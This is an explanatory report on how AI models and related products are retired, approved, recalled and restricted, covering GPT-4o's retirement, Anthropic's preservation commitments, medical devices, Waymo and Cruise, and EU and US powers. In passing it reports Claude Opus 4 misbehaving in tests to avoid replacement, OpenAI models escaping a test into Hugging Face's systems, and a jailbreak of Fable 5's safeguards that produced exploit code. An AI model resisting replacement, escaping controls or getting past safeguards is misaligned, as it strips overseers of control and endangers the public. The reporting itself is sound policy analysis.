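For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used a smaller OpenAI model to classify them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% said no alternative was equivalent. Only 2% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found that 78% of Japanese-language posts about the August removal of GPT-4o expressed attachment, compared with 38% of English-language posts.

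*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) set out to test the claim that later models became colder across generations of GPT models and, as its title indicates, found that empathy had not changed. Users may have been reacting to other differences, such as stronger guardrails, or to the loss of a familiar voice.

The broadest study, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 occasions on which a company changed or ended an AI companion. For 19 of them, it examined 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. It used software to measure signs of distress, and posts from three unrelated communities to allow for wider trends. After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2%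 would afterwards.

The odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more when the company removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a model or romantic roleplay, than after other changes. The odds of loneliness rose 49% more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version. Only 8 of the 30 changes came with such help, and 10 with adequate warning.

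These results support giving people help as well as notice, but the figures are less reliable than they look. Do and colleagues mostly included changes that had already caused public complaints, which would exaggerate the average effect. Their classifiers had been right about 90% of the time in earlier tests. If 2% of posts are truly suicidal and the classifiers wrongly flag 10% of the rest, about five out of six flagged posts are false alarms. Some of these false alarms may have come from users who wrote that a company had "killed" their companion.

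Users seem more attached to AI companions than to other products. In a survey described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), users of Replika, a companion app, expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology, though less than that of a beloved pet.

Reversing a retirement can prolong users' distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that people who thought a change could be undone got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, while those who ended the relationship themselves found more closure. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, users got six more months with the model but also learned that protest worked. Announcing a firm end date at the same time might have kept most of the benefit while discouraging false hope.

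### Preserving the models

Caswell (2026) points out in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retired models are rarely deleted. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences it has about future models.

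Anthropic gave four reasons for taking care when it retires models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes misbehaved to avoid being replaced when it had no acceptable alternative, so retiring models more gently might reduce that risk. Most speculatively, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

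The first two reasons are straightforward, although stored weights help users and outside researchers only if Anthropic makes them available. The safety argument requires a model to know about the promise and believe it. Even then, the model could object to being switched off, or to a successor with different values. On welfare, Anthropic acknowledges that the context of an interview and a model's trust in the company can bias the answers. A model trained on human writing may also write movingly about its own end whether or not it experiences anything.

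Anthropic made no general commitment to act on these preferences, but it acted on some. Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users who would miss a retiring model, and Anthropic published a guide for them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, is still available to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API. After the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections, Anthropic suggested a blog and began publishing the model's weekly essays (Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). A sceptic could call this marketing, and it probably helps the company's image. Storing the weights costs little enough to be worthwhile even if the welfare argument is wrong.

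Anthropic has not treated other Claude models the same way. A Change.org petition asked Anthropic not to retire Sonnet 4.5 before 29 September 2026, the earliest date the company had given, and then to keep the model permanently. Anthropic announced the retirement on 30 September and completed it two months later.

Preserving a retired model's weights makes it possible to bring the model back later, but running it also requires compatible software and hardware. Storage also creates a security risk, because a thief could copy a dangerous model years after its retirement. A promise to keep the weights for as long as the company exists does not cover what a buyer or a bankruptcy court would do with them.

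### Sunset clauses

Under a sunset clause, a feature ends on a set date unless someone renews it based on evidence. Its supporters must therefore show that it is still worth keeping, whereas normally an employee who suspects that a feature does harm must persuade colleagues to remove it.

Anthropic and Google publish the earliest dates on which they might retire each model, which protects customers from losing a model too soon. Models are still often retired quickly, and Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 exactly a year after its release. But the features built on a model usually move to its successor without a new decision about whether to keep them. A companion character can remain available after five models have been retired, without anyone having to check whether its users are better off than when it launched.

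A fixed review would help most with harms that develop too slowly for a canary release to reveal, such as growing dependence. It would also give the company a reason to collect evidence from the start. Users who know the end date from the beginning may rely on the feature less, or at least prepare for its loss.

Firms have good reasons to dislike sunset clauses. Business customers won't build on something that might vanish in a year, and reviews take time from people who could be making new products. Reviews can also remove useful features. Suppose a company has 200 features, of which 10 do more harm than good, and its reviews catch 60% of the harmful ones but wrongly end 5% of the rest. On average, it would remove 6 harmful features and 9.5 useful ones. If it reviewed only its 20 riskiest features, and 6 of those were harmful, it would remove 3.6 harmful features and only 0.7 useful ones.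 Sunset clauses therefore make most sense at the highest risk levels.

Renewal can also become a formality, especially if the feature already earns money and the team that built it gathers the evidence. As with the conditions for stopping a release, it helps to write the renewal test before launch and have someone outside the team apply it.

Public bodies have more experience with expiry dates. Most Texas state agencies are abolished on a set date unless the legislature reviews and renews them, typically every 12 years. The legislature has abolished dozens since the late 1970s but renews most. The EU approves the active substances in pesticides for a limited period, usually up to ten years at first, and manufacturers must submit evidence to renew the approval. If the assessment runs late through no fault of the manufacturer, the EU extends the approval, so a delay keeps the product on the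 market.

A 2023 French law allowed the police and other security services to test software that looks for unusual events in video from public places, such as crowd surges or abandoned bags, around the Paris Olympics and until 31 March 2025. An evaluation committee found that the software performed unevenly, but the government still sought an extension to 2027. The Constitutional Council struck down the first attempt because parliament had attached it to an unrelated law, and the government put the extension into another bill. The expiry date forced a public decision about whether to continue the experiment.

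## Staged approval and recall in medicine and driverless cars

Some regulators use much tighter controls than an expiry date. In the United States, most companies need permission to sell a medical device, and California requires several permits to run driverless taxis. Companies in both fields must also report certain faults and carry out recalls, which leaves a public record of how often approved AI products go wrong.

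### From a silent trial to routine use

Careful researchers test a clinical AI tool in roughly four steps. They start with a silent trial, the medical name for a shadow run, in which no doctor acts on the tool's results. A few clinicians then use it under close observation. If that goes well, they run a larger trial comparing patients treated with and without the tool, ideally assigned at random. The hospital then monitors the tool for as long as staff use it.

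Suppose a tool warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a hospital tests it silently on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom develop sepsis. If the tool detects 80% of those cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of the other patients, it gives 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones. The silent trial can measure these error rates, but it takes the small live evaluation to show whether nurses who get about six false alarms for every correct one start ignoring them all. Twenty cases are far too few to show whether the tool saves lives, so that question requires the larger trial.

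Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, introduced AI Consult in steps. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes for possible mistakes. Clinicians had to ask an early version for advice, so Penda redesigned it to run in the background and interrupt only for serious problems. In 2025 Penda gave the new version to only some clinicians, with a settling-in period before the main comparison. At first, clinicians often left the most serious warnings unresolved, but this became much less common after Penda began coaching them.

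*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians who had the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The results are encouraging, but patients did not report significantly better outcomes, and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, took part in the study.

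### Approving future updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the changed version. This suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. A manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a version from December 2024.

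A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in adults' brain scans and moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. Its plan allows retraining on new scans, provided that each version detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed test set and wrongly flags at most 10% of the other scans. A retrained version that detects 93% and wrongly flags 8% meets both requirements, so the company can release it and record the results. The company would need a new application to let the software clear normal scans without a radiologist, however accurate the software was, because it would have a new purpose and nobody would be there to notice a stroke it had missed.

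The plan allows retraining, but the company could not use it to release a retrained version that detected only 89% of strokes, because that falls below the fixed limit. If each version instead only had to come within one percentage point of the last, ten updates could lower detection from 93% to 83% without breaking the rule.

The FDA approves the tests in advance and doesn't review each result before release, which allows faster updates but gives it less control. A fault that neither the company nor the FDA thought to test for could still reach patients, much as OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter people reached its users.

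### How often companies recall AI devices

Two recent studies matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall records.

| | Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* |
|---|---|---|
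| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43.4% of recalls came within 12 months of clearance | Half of the recalled devices had a recall within 458 days |
| Link to clinical testing | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation | Recalls of 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one |

The first study counts every recall of every device, so its 60 devices account for 182 recalls. Lee and colleagues note that the share in the first year was about double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route, known as 510(k). A manufacturer using that route must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but doesn't have to test it prospectively on people. For most AI devices, the careful sequence of trials is therefore good practice rather than a legal requirement.

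Devices with and without clinical studies differ in other ways, so testing may not explain all of the gap between their recall rates of 2.6% and 7.8%. Ren and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences and estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. The uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the gap between them. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link after their own adjustments, but they didn't adjust for whether a device included hardware. That seems to matter a great deal, because manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of the standalone software.

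The term "clinical study" can also reveal very little about how a device was tested. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, and only four of those reports gave details of the study's design.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm because a company that monitors its product closely will find more faults than one that doesn't. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the Lee study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The study suggests that investors may push these companies to launch early, though the companies may also have more products in use and more staff looking for problems. Neither study counts software fixes that manufacturers didn't label as recalls.

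The reasons for recalls are more useful to a product team. In the Ren study, 12 of the 43 recalled devices had reports of usage problems, in which people didn't use the product as its manufacturer expected. Slightly fewer had reports of software faults. A silent trial would miss usage problems.

Companies can take years to correct a fault after starting a recall. When Lee and colleagues checked, 108 of the 182 recalls remained unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. They suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

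### California's sequence of permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company can operate driverless cars on public roads. Under rules described in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then tests them without one, and then applies for commercial deployment. It must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and submit a safety case.

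Carrying passengers requires separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which sets different requirements for free pilot rides and paid rides. CPUC (2026) describes both in its August approval of a request from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Approval also depends on location. CBS News reported that Waymo still needed the commission's approval to expand to San Diego after the DMV had approved a larger area.

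Few companies get through the whole sequence. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver, six had received one to test without a driver, and three had received one for driverless deployment. Cruise, one of those three, had lost its deployment permit.

The mileage requirement is too low to show that a car is safe. According to Waymo, human drivers in its areas have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A driver with that record would have an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. By the rule of three, a company would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its cars did better, and about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show the same for those crashes. The DMV therefore has to rely heavily on the safety case.

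### When Waymo removes the safety driver

Waymo published the reasoning behind its release decisions in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). The central principle is the "avoidance of unreasonable risk," and Waymo applies its methods to every new environment and operating condition. After approving a release, it checks whether the cars perform as well as it predicted.

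In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò and colleagues at Waymo list twelve criteria for releasing the company's driving system. The criteria include the predicted risk of collisions, performance in collision-avoidance tests, compliance with traffic rules, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. A car could do well on the first two and still not be ready for release because it blocked fire engines or confused pedestrians.

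Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo starts in a new city with trials on closed courses, then expands testing on public roads in phases. It can approve its cars for one kind of road but not another, such as city streets but not freeways. But Waymo judges its own readiness, as AI developers do when they apply their own frameworks.

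### Recall by software update

American law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a safety defect, and installing new software can count as the remedy. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can update the software without relying on other owners to bring vehicles in. It reports each recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sometimes long after the fix. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 vehicles over software it had already replaced with a release dated November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

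Later in 2025, a software update caused a more worrying fault. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus's flashing red lights wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus and drove on before the lights went off. Waymo had installed the release widely by mid-September, and the first known case came on 22 September.

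Engineers found the cause in October. Waymo decided on an urgent fix on 30 October and installed it in steps between 5 and 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall, although all 3,067 affected vehicles already had the fix. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault.

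The correction was fairly quick, but it may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the fix because most of the reported school-bus incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing it. The agency has not yet established whether the original fault remained or the cars had other faults. Either way, Waymo's validation of the fix had not shown how the cars would behave around school buses in daily use.

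Waymo can also restrict where its cars drive before it has a fix. On 20 April 2026, an empty car drove slowly into a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. That day, the company stopped its cars from using faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on 6 May, lists this restriction as an interim remedy, with a permanent one still in development.

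### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 show what can happen when a company resumes service too soon. In April, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then resumed it after improving how it tracked planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

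The new software didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo made another update. According to the recall notice, three cars entered a closed section within days of that update. The DMV then barred Waymo from all California freeways, effective 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will stay until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo also stopped its freeway service in other states.

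On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The recall for closed freeway lanes still had no remedy. The other followed a collision and concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

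Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall, but even if none of the roughly 24 entries since April had caused a collision, the chance of one could still be as high as 12% per entry. Construction workers on foot would be most at risk.

### Why Cruise lost its permits and Waymo kept them

Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

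On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, including by not initially showing officials the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise disputed this at the time. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars. In 2024 it admitted giving NHTSA a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

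| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Waymo and closed freeway lanes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The car misjudged the crash and tried to pull over | An update changed how cars predicted other road users | Cars failed to recognise closures or gave priority to avoiding other hazards |
| Speed | State suspension after 22 days, nationwide halt after 24 | 44 days from the first known case to the start of the fix | Company restriction a day after the May incidents, state ban after new ones in November |
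| Reported harm | One serious injury | No collisions | No collisions or injuries in the incidents behind the November recall |
| Consequence for the company | Lost both driverless permits and later closed its robotaxi business | Recall, then an investigation of the remedy | Two recalls and a halt to all freeway rides, while city service continued |

The injury only partly explains the difference in consequences. A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, and the company kept its permits. It told NHTSA about the crash the same day and reported minor injuries, and the agency opened an investigation. In Cruise's case, the injury was more severe and the car's own manoeuvre had added to it. But Cruise also lost officials' trust, and a regulator that can't rely on a company's reports has little basis for letting it continue under narrower limits.

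Waymo reported its freeway incidents, but reporting them didn't prevent more. The DMV's ban applied only to the roads where the incidents happened, so passengers could still use Waymo in the city. The 2026 rules explicitly allow targeted restrictions on fleet size, location, speed or operation in certain weather. A regulator may act sooner when it can restrict part of a service instead of having to shut it all down or leave it alone.

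### Miles and crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares its crash rates with the company's estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
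| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo made these calculations itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data so that others can check the results. The comparison still involves some judgement, because Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of crashes that are never reported to the police. The advantage over human drivers also varies by city. Injury crashes were 90% less common in San Francisco and 65% less common in Los Angeles.

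Differences this large are hard to explain away, at least for city streets. But the human estimates leave out freeways, where Waymo had the most trouble in 2026, so the comparison is of little use there. A good average can also hide a fault in one unusual situation. Cars that avoid hundreds of ordinary crashes might still be worse than people at stopping for school buses, and a regulator has good reason to demand a fix before a child is hurt.

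### What general-purpose AI can borrow

A chatbot developer could agree with a regulator or an outside assessor on limits to future changes. Routine filter adjustments might go ahead if the new version passed fixed tests, while a new training signal or permission to spend users' money would need separate review. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users would probably have needed such a review, because it added a reward based on users' ratings.

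Incident reporting should carry over well too. NHTSA requires all operators of driverless cars to report crashes by the same rules, which makes it possible to compare companies and notice repeated faults. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. AI developers could similarly be required to report every case in which their agents enter a computer system without permission. It would be harder to define a reportable case of bad advice, since a user may never learn that the advice was bad.

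Regulators could also issue permits that they can narrow or revoke. Instead of ordering a developer to shut down a model, a regulator could bar the model from browsing the web or writing code for power stations. This works for a hosted model because the developer still controls it, just as Waymo can easily recall its cars because it controls every one on the road. It would not work for open weights. Banning a chatbot from one use is also harder to enforce than banning a car from freeways, because a car's location is easy to check, while a user can describe a power station's software without saying what it is for.

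Medical devices and driverless cars differ from general-purpose AI models mainly in having a defined use and a measurable failure rate. A stroke detector either finds the stroke or misses it, and a taxi company can count injuries per million miles. A general-purpose model writes poems, gives legal advice and repairs software, so an average failure rate over all its conversations would mean very little, and there is often no human rate to compare it with. Its failures can also come from people who deliberately search for weaknesses, which past rates don't predict.

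Developers can avoid much of this problem when they build a narrower product on a general model. GPT-4o has no single purpose, but AI Consult, which is built on it, checks clinicians' notes for mistakes, and physicians can count how many it prevents. A regulator could require a silent trial, a small live evaluation and a change control plan for that product. The regulator would learn little from these about what someone could do with the same model in a different application.

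## Government powers over release and withdrawal

California could bar Waymo from freeways because the company needs a permit to drive there. Developers of general-purpose AI models don't need a permit to release them in the United States or the European Union. Governments can still delay, restrict or end a release, but they have to use a mixture of laws, some written for other purposes.

| Authority | What it can do | Legal basis |
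|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | AI Act, Article 93 |
| Product regulators in EU countries | Order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system | AI Act, Article 79 |
| US Commerce Department | Cut off foreign nationals' access to a model | Export control law |
| US security agencies | Examine a model before release, if the developer agrees | Executive order of 2 June 2026 |
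| California and New York | Demand safety frameworks and incident reports, and seek fines | State laws on advanced AI |

Privacy law can also stop a product. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks.

### Correction, withdrawal and recall in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. Under Article 20, a company that has reason to believe its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell the businesses that use the system. Withdrawal stops the system from reaching new customers, while recall means retrieving it from existing customers or disabling it.

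Suppose a developer finds that its hiring tool, which 300 employers use, scores women lower than equally qualified men. If the developer only withdrew the tool from the market, those employers could keep using it. If the developer hosts the tool, it can recall the tool by switching it off.

When a company does too little about an AI system's risks, the regulator in an EU country can investigate. If the system breaks the AI Act, the regulator can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company still doesn't act, the regulator can ban or restrict the system in its own country. Other EU countries must do the same unless one of them or the European Commission objects within three months.

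The European Commission supervises general-purpose models itself. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". For a recall, the article requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate, so the evidence the Commission would need is less clear.

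A developer that refuses the Commission's request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI earned $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If it earned that much every quarter, 3% of its annual turnover would be about $800 million. The Commission can first hold talks with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. The developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

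The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, normally 10²⁵ computing operations in training. It may therefore alert the Commission to a model before release, but the developer doesn't have to wait for the Commission's reply or approval. If the developer then publishes the weights, a recall could remove the official download page but not the copies people have already downloaded.

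In 2026 the EU amended the Act to give companies more time to prepare for the high-risk rules. The dates for general-purpose models stayed the same.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
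| High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The Commission can therefore already request the recall of a powerful chatbot's underlying model, but Article 20 will not require the developer of the biased hiring tool to withdraw it until December 2027. The developer could still face claims under existing discrimination law.

### Incident reports and the state laws

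Regulators can stop a product only if they learn that something has gone wrong, so these laws also require developers to report serious incidents.

| Law | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days after the company learns of the incident, 10 for a death, and 2 for widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
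| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which OpenAI earned about every 20 minutes in the second quarter. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

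Neither California's law nor New York's RAISE Act lets an official stop a release. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Under California's law, the state can seek a fine if a developer skips safeguards that its own framework requires before release. The developer can avoid the fine by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

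The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it is to define an incident. OpenAI's models escaped a test and entered the company's systems, but nobody was hurt. Under California's law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A case without injury can still count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack meets that description.

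### The executive order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials measure the models' abilities with classified tests.

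A participating developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use their early access to protect critical infrastructure. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, notes that the public usually gets a model only after the partners do. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another two weeks, the public would wait 44 days.

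The length of the review was a compromise. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order states that its review provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. But it leaves intact any powers agencies have under other laws, and it gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. A developer could therefore cooperate fully with the review and still receive a binding order from another part of the government. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's analysis, called the framework "voluntary in form" because of the government structures behind it. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of its powers under other laws.

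### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with two sets of safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone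 and left its other models running. The directive was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The administration said it acted on national security grounds because it feared hostile actors could get past the models' safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

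The government had some good reasons for concern. Fable 5's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and hacking abilities that Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations. Outside researchers had found a gap in those safeguards by the third day after launch, and someone might soon have found a larger one. The government could also lift a suspension if the concern proved unfounded, but a successful attack on a hospital or a bank might be impossible to undo.

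Anthropic complied with the directive but called it a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the bypass technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and that it had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. It argued that developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models if one narrow bypass were enough to force a recall.

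Anthropic also objected to how the government had acted. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was set out in law, transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after it went offline. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

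Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and some users soon complained that the model had become worse. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

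### Whether the bypass justified a shutdown

Anthropic's strongest evidence came from tests it ran after the directive. Three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. If these results are correct, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have done the same work with another model right away.

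These were Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a great deal of money at stake. But according to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also sent the directive.

The results cast more doubt on the length of the suspension than on the government's original decision. On 12 June, officials could not be sure how far the technique would extend, and a short pause would have let them find out. Running the same prompts on other public models takes days rather than weeks. Once the results were in, there was little reason to keep Fable 5 offline while Anthropic built a filter against something that many other models would still do. The government has not explained in detail why it waited, so it may have had evidence that Anthropic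 didn't know about.

Export law was also a poor fit for the danger. It restricts access by nationality, but a criminal in Ohio could use a jailbreak as easily as one in Moscow. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the directive would have left the criminal in Ohio with access and locked out foreign employees who might have helped to fix the problem. It stopped domestic criminals only because Anthropic couldn't restrict access by nationality alone. The directive also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it to find and repair their own flaws.

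Some people suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The later restrictions on OpenAI suggest that the government was worried about this class of models in general. But the government hasn't published its reasons, so outsiders can't rule out either explanation.

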